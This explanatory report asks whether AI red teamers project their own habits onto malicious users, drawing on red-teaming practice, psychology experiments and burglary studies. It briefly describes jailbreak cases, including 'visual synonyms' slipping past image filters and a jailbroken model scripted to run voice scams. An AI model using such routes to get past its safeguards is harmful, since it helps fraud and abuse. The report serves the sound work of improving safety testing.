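# Why red teamers may misjudge how real malicious users exploit AI systems

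## What AI red teams do and what they must assume about attackers

AI red teaming is the authorised attempt to make an AI system fail or help with harm, so that its makers find its weaknesses before anyone else does. Red teamers play the attacker, for example by trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison or to write software that steals passwords. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and adds that testers often work under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. This definition also covers flaws that need no attacker, such as invented facts and biased answers. But much red teaming concerns malicious users, people who use an AI system to harm, defraud or break the law, and red teamers who test for misuse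 must make assumptions about who those people are.

The term "red team" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from these war games to the US National Security Agency, whose red teams began probing classified computer systems in the 1980s, and then to AI. An AI company's opponent is anyone who can open an account, rather than a particular army as in the war games.

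Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules that stop an AI system from helping with harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes them as layers, with blocking and monitoring on top of the model's own training. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give help that its safeguards should block.

A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what route they would take. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines threat modelling more loosely, as a process of finding vulnerabilities and anticipating how a system could cause harm, which a developer can do without specifying who the attacker is. Threat emulation, or adversary emulation, is red teaming that copies the goals, skills, tools and limits of a particular kind of attacker. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha,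 Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats emulation as the defining feature of red teaming in cybersecurity. In AI, red teaming covers much more, and Majumdar and colleagues find no consensus on its scope, its structure or how to judge the results.

### Who does the testing

Company staff do some of the red teaming. Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by the time Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) wrote up its lessons. Developers also bring in outsiders with knowledge their staff lack. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI prioritized fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, but gave more weight to experience with misinformation and biased pictures for the image generator DALL-E 3. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026)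 describes a similar arrangement at Microsoft, an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts.

Red teaming also takes place in public contests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the model-testing company Gray Swan, lists 19 competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot with NIST in autumn 2024 that was open to any US resident aged 18 or over. The 457 people who enrolled had to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make mistakes, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

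Red teams can also automate attacks, with one model writing hostile prompts and another grading the answers. Human and automated testing often build on each other. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on those from its human red teamers. Automation of this kind repeats the original red teamers' assumptions about attackers on a larger scale.

### From threat model to report

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI starts a red-teaming exercise by listing its open questions about the system and the threat models that testers should consider. It picks testers to match, then chooses which version of the system to give them. Testers can see what the raw model can do if they get an early snapshot without safeguards, or what a user would encounter if they get the finished product, which includes detection and account rules that earlier versions may lack.

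Next, the testers receive an interface and instructions, which may leave them free to explore or may prescribe particular threat models. They attack the model and, for each finding, record the exchange, the type of harm, a severity rating and any context that explains the rating. Staff then compare the findings with company policy and turn the useful ones into automated tests for later models. The public usually sees a summary in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model.

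Red teaming works well for finding vulnerabilities. Red teamers on OpenAI's DALL-E project discovered that "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like what a filter blocks, could get past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Finding and fixing this flaw didn't require knowing who would want such images or how many people would think of the trick.

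Microsoft's team describes an exercise under five headings: the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness and the impact. The methods to try and the impact to worry about both depend on who the actor is.

### Finding weaknesses and predicting use

A red team can try to find out whether an AI system can be made to fail, or what malicious users will do with it. Readers of a red-team report easily mistake proof that a system can fail for a forecast of how malicious users will exploit it.

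Suppose a fraudster emails company bookkeepers, posing as a supplier whose bank account has changed. His English is poor, and he only wants a chatbot to write fluent emails. A red team spends two weeks testing the same chatbot and finds a long, ingenious jailbreak that makes it write password-stealing software. The vulnerability is real and the developer should fix it, but the fix will not affect the fraudster. His emails read like ordinary business correspondence, so the chatbot writes them without a jailbreak.

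Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's red team jailbroke a language model, gave it instructions on how to persuade people, and connected it to speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a scam victim. This shows that an automated voice scam is feasible, but not whether fraudsters would bother to build one while plain emails still make money.

Test scores have the same limit. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt breaks the chemical-weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4%, and of Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7%. These figures help compare the two models' defences, but they don't measure how many people outside the test want a chemical weapon.

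Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely ask what the same person could have managed with a web search. They want developers to measure uplift, the amount that a system adds to a person's ability to do harm, as a ratio:

*U* = (performance of people with the AI system) ÷ (performance of people without it)

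If the fraudster can write ten passable letters an hour with a translation program and twelve with the chatbot, *U* is 1.2. If someone could not do the task without the system, *U* is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues say these cases need the closest scrutiny.

Uplift is a closer measure of actual harm than a list of jailbreaks, but it only measures what people can do when an experimenter sets them a task. It doesn't measure what they would choose to do or how many of them there are. An uplift ratio of 1.2 across thousands of fraudsters may cost victims more than a ratio of 5 in a crime that hardly anyone attempts. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing red teaming, which identifies failures, with field testing, which establishes how often those failures occur in regular use. Field testing is hard to arrange for crime because fraudsters do not volunteer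 to take part.

### Four guesses about the attacker

To predict how attackers will exploit a weakness, a red teamer has to guess their skill, motive, effort and available alternatives.

Developers' own documents give uneven guidance on attackers' skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects every description of an attacker that twelve AI developers' safety policies give in connection with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The start-up Magic gave the most concrete description, of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either area. Red teamers and attackers may also have different kinds of skill.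 A red teamer may be very good at prompting but have no idea how to move stolen money, while a working fraudster may know how to move the money but not how to prompt well.

What counts as success depends on the attacker's motive. Participants in the NIST pilot tried to produce as many violations as they could, so even strange violations that would be useless to a criminal counted. Majumdar and colleagues warn against treating red teaming this way, as a hunt for clever "gotcha" flags. Motive is also hard to infer from a prompt. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), an account from the contractor Scale AI, points out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders.

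A tester with a two-week contract keeps going after a refusal because the job requires it. A malicious user may rephrase once and give up, or may have months to spare. Red teams have to guess how much effort an attacker will make, and that guess affects how they score a test. Zhang asks whether an evaluator should count a model as capable when it succeeds at least once in five attempts or at least once in a hundred, and the answer depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has. A malicious user also has reasons to stop that an authorised tester lacks, because the company might close their account or give their name to the police.

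An attacker's alternatives are perhaps the easiest thing for a red teamer to forget, because the red teamer is assigned one system and can't switch to another. An attacker can use a search engine, buy a tool, ask an accomplice or try another model. Oathout and colleagues put 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to a range of models. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer watching, gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. Someone refused by the strictest model can try a more permissive one instead of spending a week looking for a jailbreak. Sinha and colleagues relay the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores whether a web search would have turned up the forbidden content.

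Zhang proposes that evaluators specify six attributes of the attacker before they start: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These define skill and effort much more precisely than current policies do. The list omits motive and alternatives, so an evaluator could fill in all six attributes and still have to guess whether the attacker would want the model's help.

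Cyber red teams normally agree on the scope and threat model with their client before they begin. Sinha and colleagues, drawing on an earlier literature review, found no such stage in any of 99 papers on AI red teaming. Published papers are a poor guide to what companies do in private, and OpenAI's procedure does begin with threat models. Still, if a threat model names a harm but describes the attacker only vaguely, individual red teamers have to guess what the attacker is like.

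This report examines the claim that red teamers tend to assume attackers are like them. Psychologists call this tendency projection, which means assuming that other people have the same knowledge and desires as oneself and would act the same way. If so, a red teamer who enjoys clever methods would expect attackers to use them, and a persistent red teamer would expect attackers to be persistent too.

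Red teamers may misjudge attackers in either direction. They may overrate attackers' sophistication, and Majumdar and colleagues observe that real attacks are often cruder than those in academic papers. They may also overlook abuse that is dull, high in volume, or unfamiliar to them. The fluent emails are an example of dull abuse, and harassment in a language nobody on the team reads is an example of unfamiliar abuse. Majumdar and colleagues also report that most testing takes place in English. Kennedy and colleagues report a contest with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that aimed to widen the range of testing, with testers covering nine countries and languages. A team could make both errors in the same exercise, by focusing on an attacker more skilled than almost any real one and underrating the damage that ordinary offenders do.

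A developer may deliberately test against a very strong attacker, even knowing that such attackers are rare, because a single successful attack with a biological weapon would be a catastrophe. A demanding test is therefore not by itself a sign of projection. The thesis applies when red teamers, or the people who read their reports, believe the attacker they imagined is typical.

Evidence on whether red teamers misjudge malicious users comes from several fields, and much of it is indirect. Psychologists have tested how well people predict other people's choices, and criminologists have compared burglars with police officers and residents. Historical records show how offenders took up earlier tools, and studies of cybercrime forums show what their members think of generative AI. Researchers can use chat logs to compare red teamers' prompts with those of ordinary users. AI companies publish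 reports on the malicious use they have detected, but the cases they catch may differ from the ones they miss. Some predictions of AI misuse are now old enough to check against events. Proposals to base red teaming on recorded attacker behaviour depend on how reliable those records are.

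## Experiments on predicting other people's choices

In 1931 the psychologists Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in exams also expected more of it from other students. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, count more than a hundred later studies that found a similar link between how people describe themselves and what they expect of others. A red teamer's own habits could shape what they expect of an attacker in the same way. But most participants in these experiments were students guessing about their peers, and attackers probably differ from red teamers more than students differ from each other.

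### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977) named this kind of projection in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. In the most realistic of their four studies, they asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still receive their course credit. After each student decided, the researchers asked what share of the others would agree. Students who had agreed guessed 62% on average, and those who had refused guessed 33%.

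Sixty percent of the students agreed, so the willing students' average guess was nearly right and the unwilling students' was far off. Exactly half the students agreed to wear the "Repent" board. Those who agreed guessed that 64% would do so, while those who refused guessed 23%.

Questionnaires gave similar results. Ross and colleagues asked 320 students to imagine one of four situations, such as getting a speeding ticket with several wrong details. Students who would pay the $20 fine thought that 72% of their peers would pay too, while students who would go to court thought that 52% would pay. Another 80 students described themselves on a list of traits, habits and expectations, and estimated how common each was among students. On 32 of the 34 usable items, students who fitted the description gave higher estimates than students who did not. The differences were negligible for everyday activities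 such as watching television.

People can show the false consensus effect even when they know they are in the minority. Ross and colleagues note that a man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few others would, and they predict only that he finds it less strange than everyone else does. Likewise, a red teamer who spends an evening on a twelve-step jailbreak may know that most fraudsters wouldn't bother, and still overestimate how many would.

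Ross and colleagues also asked students to judge the character of someone who had agreed to wear the board and someone who had refused. Students who had themselves refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed. If red teamers do the same, a fraudster who gives up after one refusal will strike them as lazy or stupid, when he may have switched to another chatbot.

Later research has mostly confirmed the effect. *False Consensus Effect* (Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári) summarises a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests, which found a moderate average effect. It also describes a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira of lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites, whose estimates of public opinion tended to follow their own opinions. Many of these people need to understand public opinion for their work, so professional experience may not protect red teamers from this bias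 either.

### When projection is a reasonable guess

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who studied judgement, argued in 1989 that the Stanford students may have reasoned well. A person's own choice is evidence about what people choose, and someone with no other evidence should use it. Krueger and Clement explain the point with an urn that holds an unknown mix of coloured chips. Someone who has drawn a blue chip should estimate a higher share of blue chips than someone who has not.

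Suppose that the chips are blue or red, and that every share of blue from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start. For someone who has seen *n* chips, *k* of them blue, Bayes's rule gives

estimated share of blue = (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

A person who draws one blue chip should therefore estimate that 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, of the chips are blue, and a person who draws one red chip should estimate 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, though neither person has made a mistake. The two groups in the sandwich-board study differed by 29 points, which is less than the gap this rule would produce between students who knew nothing about their peers.

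The disagreement should shrink as both people see more evidence. If they watch ten more draws, four of them blue, the first person has seen 5 blue chips out of 11 and should estimate 46%, while the second has seen 4 out of 11 and should estimate 38%. After a hundred more draws, their estimates should differ by only about one percentage point because of their own first chips.

Krueger and Clement tested whether people give their own choices less weight when they have other evidence. In their study, 122 students at Brown University agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality test. The students later estimated what percentage of adults would agree with each statement. Some first read a warning about the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own choices, some saw the true percentage after every estimate, and some got both. For all 40 statements, students who agreed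 gave a higher average estimate than students who disagreed.

To separate bias from sensible inference, Krueger and Clement checked whether each student's overestimates fell mainly on statements the student agreed with. They did, though the average correlation was small (0.16), and neither the warning nor the feedback reduced it significantly. In another of their experiments, some bias remained even after participants learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer.

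Dawes's argument applies less well to red teamers than to students, because it requires the person guessing to belong to the population in question. A Stanford student guessing about other Stanford students meets that requirement. Red teamers have a legal job that they got partly because they are good at breaking models, so their taste for long jailbreaks is evidence about people like them. Those people may include hobbyists who break models for fun and sell the prompts, but probably not people who run romance scams.

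Red teamers may also project less onto criminals than students do onto other students. Krueger and Clement report that an earlier experiment by Krueger and Zeiger found excess projection when participants judged the general population or their own sex, but not when they judged a group they did not belong to. Most red teamers presumably see fraudsters as such a group. This is the best evidence in the psychological literature against a simple version of the thesis that red teamers picture attackers like themselves.

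Intelligence analysts nevertheless worry about projection onto opponents, which they call mirror imaging. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) as filling gaps in one's knowledge of the other side by assuming it will act as one's own side would in the same circumstances. An analyst who reasons "if I were running the Indian government" is mirror imaging, and Heuer linked the habit to US intelligence's failure to foresee India's 1998 nuclear tests. Like Dawes, he accepted that people may have to reason this way when they know nothing better, but he thought it dangerous because people in other cultures think differently.

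Failures like this one show that mirror imaging can mislead analysts, but not how often it does, because nobody investigates the cases in which an analyst correctly assumed that an opponent would act sensibly by American standards.

### Experts and beginners

Red teamers also have to guess how much attackers know, and experts are poor judges of what beginners find difficult. *The curse of expertise* (Hinds, 1999) compared how well people with different levels of experience could predict beginners' performance. According to the training company OpenSesame, the task was learning to use a mobile phone, then still a novelty, to do things such as save and erase a voicemail message. The experts underestimated how long beginners would need.

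Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, found that this error grew as people learned. They had 131 students go through the same 40 trivia questions three times. After answering each question, a student saw the correct answer and then estimated what percentage of untrained students would know it. Tullis and Feder already had the true percentages from a separate group of 100 students, who got 44% right on average.

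By the third round, participants had learned many of the answers. Their average estimate was now further from the truth, and they were less able to tell which questions other people would find hard. Both changes were fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation.

Tullis and Feder's data suggest that the students' estimates suffered because their own experience had become useless as a guide, rather than because they couldn't put aside what they knew. In the first round, a student who struggled with a question had a good clue that others would struggle too, but students lost that clue once they knew every answer. They relied less on their own experience as they learned, and when the researchers made participants rely less on their own knowledge, their estimates did not improve.

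Telling experienced red teamers not to think like experts may therefore help little. Someone who has written hundreds of jailbreaks may no longer be able to tell which of them a beginner could have found. A company would learn more by watching beginners try to write jailbreaks.

These experiments suggest that red teamers will overestimate attackers' skill at prompting, where the red teamer is the expert. They provide little evidence about skills in which the attacker is the expert, such as moving stolen money. A red teamer may think moving stolen money is harder than it is, or forget to consider it.

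### Imagining the other person's view

A natural remedy for projection is to ask red teamers to take the attacker's perspective. In a survey reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018), 336 respondents were told about several tests of understanding other people, and 68% predicted that taking the other person's perspective would improve the scores.

Eyal and colleagues found that taking another person's perspective did not help people judge that person more accurately. In their first 15 experiments, participants tried to read emotions from faces, eyes or postures, spot fake smiles, or detect lies. Those told to adopt the other person's perspective did slightly worse overall than those given no such instruction, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In nine more experiments, participants predicted the opinions and preferences of other people, including their own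 partners, and taking the other's perspective did not help there either.

In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 statements on a seven-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some predictors could use any strategy they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements. The predictors then estimated how many ratings they had got exactly right.

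| What the predictor did | Ratings predicted exactly, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Wrote about the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.35 and 7.43 | 13.53 and 14.45 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

The drop from 4.90 to 3.95 could be chance, but the people who wrote about their partner's day did significantly worse on another measure, the average distance between prediction and answer. Asking their partner helped people a great deal, but only with the statements the couple had discussed. Everyone was far too confident, and people who had asked were barely more confident than people who had only imagined their partner's perspective.

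A red team that writes a profile of an imaginary fraudster before testing does much the same as the people who wrote about their partner's day. Those people had been with their partners for ten years on average, and the team knows far less about the fraudster. A vivid profile may make the team feel that it understands the attacker without adding any information about what he does.

Eyal and colleagues also explain why projecting less does not necessarily make people's predictions more accurate. When they combined the results of their experiments with couples and strangers, perspective taking seemed to reduce projection a little, although the reduction was not statistically significant. What people relied on instead was no more accurate. In an older study by Hoch, married people would have predicted each other better if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them about everything.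 In a series of competitive negotiations, people who took their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be.

The negotiation result suggests another reason why a red teamer might imagine too capable an attacker. A red teamer who tries hard not to project may fall back on a stereotype, such as the brilliant hacker of films. An ingenious red teamer who does project would imagine much the same attacker, so overrating the attacker does not by itself prove that the red teamer was projecting.

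Questions are likely to get more truthful answers from couples than from malicious users. A spouse has little reason to lie about wanting to spend a year in Paris, but a fraudster has good reason to mislead someone who asks about his methods. Still, the experiment with couples shows that asking questions for five minutes can improve predictions more than spending five minutes imagining the other person's view, even when the two people already know each other well.

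### Acting out a conflict

Guessing an opponent's decision is closer to what red teamers do than guessing a spouse's opinion. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, used nine real conflicts whose outcomes they knew to test the usual advice to stand in the other side's shoes. They call this role thinking, which means considering how each party sees the situation and predicting the decision from that.

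Green and Armstrong collected 101 forecasts from 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 107 forecasts from 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

They compared these forecasts with simulated interaction, in which people act out the conflict. Each participant reads a short description of a role and an account of the situation, then deals with the others as the parties would. The researcher uses the group's decision as the forecast. Groups of novices using this method were right 60% of the time on the same nine conflicts.

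The method had done equally well in earlier experiments. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Armstrong and his colleagues began with five conflicts. Students using their own judgement got 27% right, 21 game theorists got 28%, and 352 students playing roles got 61%. To address the concern that these conflicts had put the game theorists at a disadvantage, Green (2004) added three conflicts of the types that game theorists preferred. Across all eight, students using their own judgement got 32% right, game theorists got 31%, and students playing roles got 62%.

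In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found the experts little more accurate. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

Interaction may help because each side's decision depends on what the others do. When a fraudster poses as a supplier with a new bank account, the bookkeeper may pay, or may phone the supplier to check. If she phones, the fraudster has to decide whether to invent an excuse or move on to another company, and his choice depends on how suspicious she sounds. A red teamer working alone must imagine all these moves and may stop after writing a clever email. If someone else plays the bookkeeper, the red teamer has to deal with her phone call even if he didn't foresee it.

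The groups may also have had advantages unrelated to interaction. Several people who discuss a problem can correct each other's mistakes and may spend longer on it than one person with a questionnaire. Comparing lone forecasters with groups of role players can't separate these advantages from the effect of interaction. Researchers would also need to test groups that discuss a conflict without playing roles.

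The number of conflicts matters more than the number of forecasts. If each of the nine conflicts counts equally, one conflict in which everybody goes from wrong to right raises the average by 11 points. The 27-point gap between the role players and the novices could therefore come from as few as three conflicts. Green and Armstrong chose the conflicts themselves, and Green's eight included the five from the first experiment, so the later scores are not fully independent confirmation. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) argued that the biases in Green's design had favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role play would be larger. But Armstrong was a long-standing advocate of role play and later became Green's co-author.

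Forecasters in these experiments also chose from a short list of possible decisions, usually three or four, judging by the chance score of 28%. Red teamers have no such list, and the abuse they overlook may be something no list would have included. The experiments show that role players are better at picking the right option from a list, but not that they would think of it unprompted.

Role play should help most when an attacker has to respond to somebody, such as a suspicious victim or a company that keeps closing the attacker's accounts. It should help less when a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite email and gets one on the first try. The choice of players may also matter. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) advises choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent, and machine-learning engineers are not very similar to members of a fraud gang.

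### Exercises with people playing attackers

The University at Albany's Center for Advanced Red Teaming has tried to turn such exercises into experiments. In *DESSRT*, Behlendorf and Ackerman (2023) had 143 university students spend eight hours planning a simulated attack on aviation. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three attacker profiles based on historical cases. After the students finished planning, the researchers gave them one of three pieces of information about the CT scanners airports use to inspect bags and asked whether they would change their plans.

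The students' methods of evading security differed significantly between the profiles, but their choices of explosives and weapons did not. After reading about the scanners, 53% of the students changed at least one part of their plan, and those with different profiles were equally likely to do so. Twenty-seven changed their target, and 18 of those said the information had influenced them.

The students may have chosen similar weapons because they relied on their own ideas whatever profile they had, which would be consistent with the projection thesis. But the historical attackers behind the profiles might also have chosen similar weapons, or about 48 students per profile might have been too few to reveal a difference. The experiment can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because Behlendorf and Ackerman varied the attacker's profile but drew all the players from the same kind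 of people. To test for projection, a researcher would give the same profile to different kinds of players and compare their plans with what real attackers did.

Two other Albany projects came closer to this design. For a 2020 exercise on biological warfare, the centre recruited 300 people from government and universities. According to University at Albany's *CEHC Red Team Exercise Studies Threat of Biological Warfare* (2020), every team combined weapons experts, country experts and "naïve" participants who knew neither subject. Because every team was mixed, comparing the teams would not show how experts and novices differ. CAOE's *Validating Adaptive Behavior Models of Adversaries for Risk Assessment* describes the other project, which set out to compare several types of red teaming with a game-theory model and with the historical record. CAOE, a research centre funded by the Department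 of Homeland Security, credits the project with a new validation method but gives no scores for the different types.

Red teaming in general has little experimental support. The University at Albany centre reviewed common advice about how to run a red team and found broad agreement that the team must be independent, but the evidence was anecdotal, with "no empirical validation". *Red Team Methodology*, a guide from Sandia National Laboratories, warns that a given red team can model some adversaries and not others. It adds that even a capable team may not use the adversary's full range of behaviour in a particular test, and that the client can't tell whether this has happened without a written model of the adversary to compare with the test.

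None of these researchers tested AI red teamers. A company that keeps records of malicious accounts could do so fairly simply. It could show red teamers the first few prompts from a real fraudster's account and ask whether he rephrased after a refusal, how many times he tried, and what he did next. It would also ask what they would have done in his place. If red teamers project their own habits onto the fraudster, those who would have kept trying should expect more persistence from him than those who would have given up early. The company could then check the account's records to see which group was closer. Criminologists have run similar comparisons between burglars and police officers.

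## Burglars compared with police officers and residents

Police officers visit burgled homes, question suspects and advise householders about locks. If this experience taught them to see a street as a burglar does, they should know which homes burglars will pick and why. Since the 1980s, psychologists and criminologists have given similar tasks to burglars, police officers and people with no experience of burglary, to find out what each group looks for.

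### Choosing between two homes

Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2009), in *Take-the-best in expert-novice decision strategies for residential burglary*, asked 40 experienced burglars, 40 police officers and 40 graduate students to pick the more likely burglary target in each of 40 pairs of homes. Each home was described by eight cues, including its location, whether it had an alarm, and whether a burglar could get in from the ground floor. To learn how people combined the cues, as well as which cues they cared about, they compared the participants' choices with the predictions of two decision rules.

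A person using the rule called take-the-best first compares the two homes on the cue they consider most important. If the homes differ on that cue, the person decides based on it alone. If they don't, the person moves to the next most important cue, and continues until they find one on which the homes differ.

Weighted adding uses every cue. The person gives each cue a weight, adds up the weights of all the features that make a home inviting to burglars, and picks the home with the higher total:

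score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈

Here *w* is the weight of a cue, and *x* is 1 if the home has the inviting feature and 0 if it does not. The two rules can give different answers for the same pair of homes, as in this example with three cues and invented weights:

| Inviting feature | Weight | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 8 | Yes | No |
| Ground-floor access | 6 | No | Yes |
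| Corner position | 5 | No | Yes |

Someone using take-the-best looks at the alarm first. Only home A lacks one, so home A is the likelier target whatever the other two rows show. Weighted adding gives home A a score of 8 and home B a score of 6 + 5 = 11. Home B is then the likelier target, because its easy access and corner position together make up for its alarm.

Take-the-best was the better model of the choices of 34 burglars (85%) and 31 police officers (77.5%), but of only one student (2.5%). The students' choices fitted weighted adding. The police officers' way of deciding was therefore much closer to the burglars' than to the students'.

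Police officers were more like students than like burglars in which cues they thought mattered. Burglars put the alarm first, while police officers and students both put ground-floor access first. The groups differed on four of the eight cues.

In the example, suppose a police officer gives ground-floor access a weight of 8 and the alarm a weight of 6. Using take-the-best, the officer picks home B because only home B has ground-floor access. A student who adds up the same weights also picks home B, by 13 to 6. The burglar uses take-the-best like the officer but picks a different home.

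A companion paper, *Differences between experts and novices in estimations of cue predictive power*, reports a study in which burglars, police officers and graduates gave each cue a weight and also ranked the cues by usefulness. The police officers' answers were again closer to the graduates' than to the burglars'. But the police officers and burglars were both more consistent than the graduates: their weights matched their rankings better, and members of each group agreed more with one another. A company that consulted several police officers would therefore get similar answers from them, and might take their agreement as a sign that they were right about burglars.

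The officers may have these priorities because they mostly see homes that a burglar entered. They can inspect the window he used, but they seldom hear about a house he skipped because it had an alarm. Neither paper tested this explanation.

The result about decision rules is less certain than it looks, because different ways of thinking can produce the same choices. If each weight is larger than all the smaller weights combined, such as 8, 4 and 2, weighted adding also picks home A, by 8 to 6. A burglar who considered every cue but cared overwhelmingly about alarms would be hard to distinguish from one who looked only at the alarm. This ambiguity doesn't affect the finding that burglars and police officers had different priorities, which matters more for red teaming.

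### Judging houses from photographs and maps

Ham-Rowbottom, Gifford and Shaw (1999), in *Defensible space theory and the police*, reached a similar conclusion about police officers using a different method. They asked 41 officers to rate how vulnerable 50 detached houses looked in photographs, then compared the ratings with 55 physical details they had scored in each photograph. The officers' ratings were related to how easily people on the road or in the house could see an intruder, to real barriers, to signs that somebody was home, and to the value of the house. Symbolic barriers, which mark out private ground without keeping anyone off it, were not related to the ratings.

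Ham-Rowbottom and colleagues concluded that police officers judge houses very much as residents do, and less as burglars do. But they took the residents' and burglars' judgements from earlier research. Shaw (1996), in *Burglars' assessments of territoriality and burglary risk from defensible space cues*, describes one earlier study, in which 23 imprisoned burglars rated 30 photographs of homes. If Ham-Rowbottom and colleagues used that study, the burglars never saw at least 20 of the officers' 50 photographs, and some of the difference between the groups could be due to their rating different houses.

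In *Criminal Expertise and Offender Decision Making*, Wright, Logie and Decker (1995) showed the same photographs of houses to 47 active burglars and about 35 non-offenders. Participants first picked out the houses that would make attractive targets. They then took a surprise memory test, for which the researchers had altered physical features of some of the houses. The burglars had paid attention to a different mix of features and remembered them better. Sex, age, race and social class could not explain the difference, so Wright and colleagues attributed it to experience.

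They also found that law-abiding people are sometimes wrong about what prevents burglary. Burglars and law-abiding people agreed, though, that a house was a less attractive target if somebody seemed to be in.

*Role of Cues in Simulated Residential Burglary* (Taylor and Nee, 1988) also found that burglars and householders partly agreed. It compared how 15 burglars in a Cork prison and 15 householders from a university community assessed a simulated neighbourhood of five houses. Both groups judged the detached house, set among trees and bushes, to be the most vulnerable. The burglars were more alert to escape routes, corner positions and missing security, and they assessed the houses more systematically.

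*Learning on the job* (Nee, van Gelder and colleagues, 2019) reviews two memory experiments by Wright, Logie and Decker. Burglars best remembered the features that matter to a burglar, followed by offenders who had never committed burglary, then police officers, then students. Police work seems to have made officers better than students at noticing these features, but they still did worse than people who had committed other crimes.

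Specialist training may bring police even closer to the burglar's view. In *What Is CPTED?*, Armitage and Monchuk interviewed ten imprisoned burglars and ten police specialists in crime prevention through environmental design, which means planning buildings and streets to make burglary harder. They found important similarities between the two groups. These specialists study what makes a house easy to burgle, which is only a small part of most officers' work. Some police officers may therefore be closer to the burglar's view than others, although interviews with 20 people can't show how large the remaining differences are.

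### Watching burglars in real and virtual houses

People made all these judgements from lists, maps or photographs. In *New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments*, Nee, White and colleagues instead watched people act out a burglary. They borrowed a two-storey house that police used for interviews, and put laptops, phones and wallets where burglars would expect to find them. Six former burglars, who had each committed several hundred burglaries, and six postgraduate students took turns to "burgle" the house by touching whatever they would have stolen.

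The former burglars all entered at the back of the house, while the students all entered at the front, in full view of the street. The burglars spent a median of 58% of their time in the parts of the house where valuables were concentrated, compared with 20% for the students. The burglars were suspicious of an upstairs room containing recording equipment and took only five items from it in total, while the students took 26. The burglars' typical haul was worth nearly £1,000 more, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

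Both groups behaved in much the same way in a simple computer model of the house, which encouraged researchers to move to virtual reality. In *Learning on the job*, Nee and colleagues sent 56 imprisoned burglars, 50 other offenders and 55 non-offenders through a virtual neighbourhood. The burglars looked around it more thoroughly than the other groups. Once inside a house, they covered less ground, spent more time in the valuable areas and chose different things to steal. The comparison with other offenders suggests that the burglars' skill came from burglary rather than from a criminal career in general.

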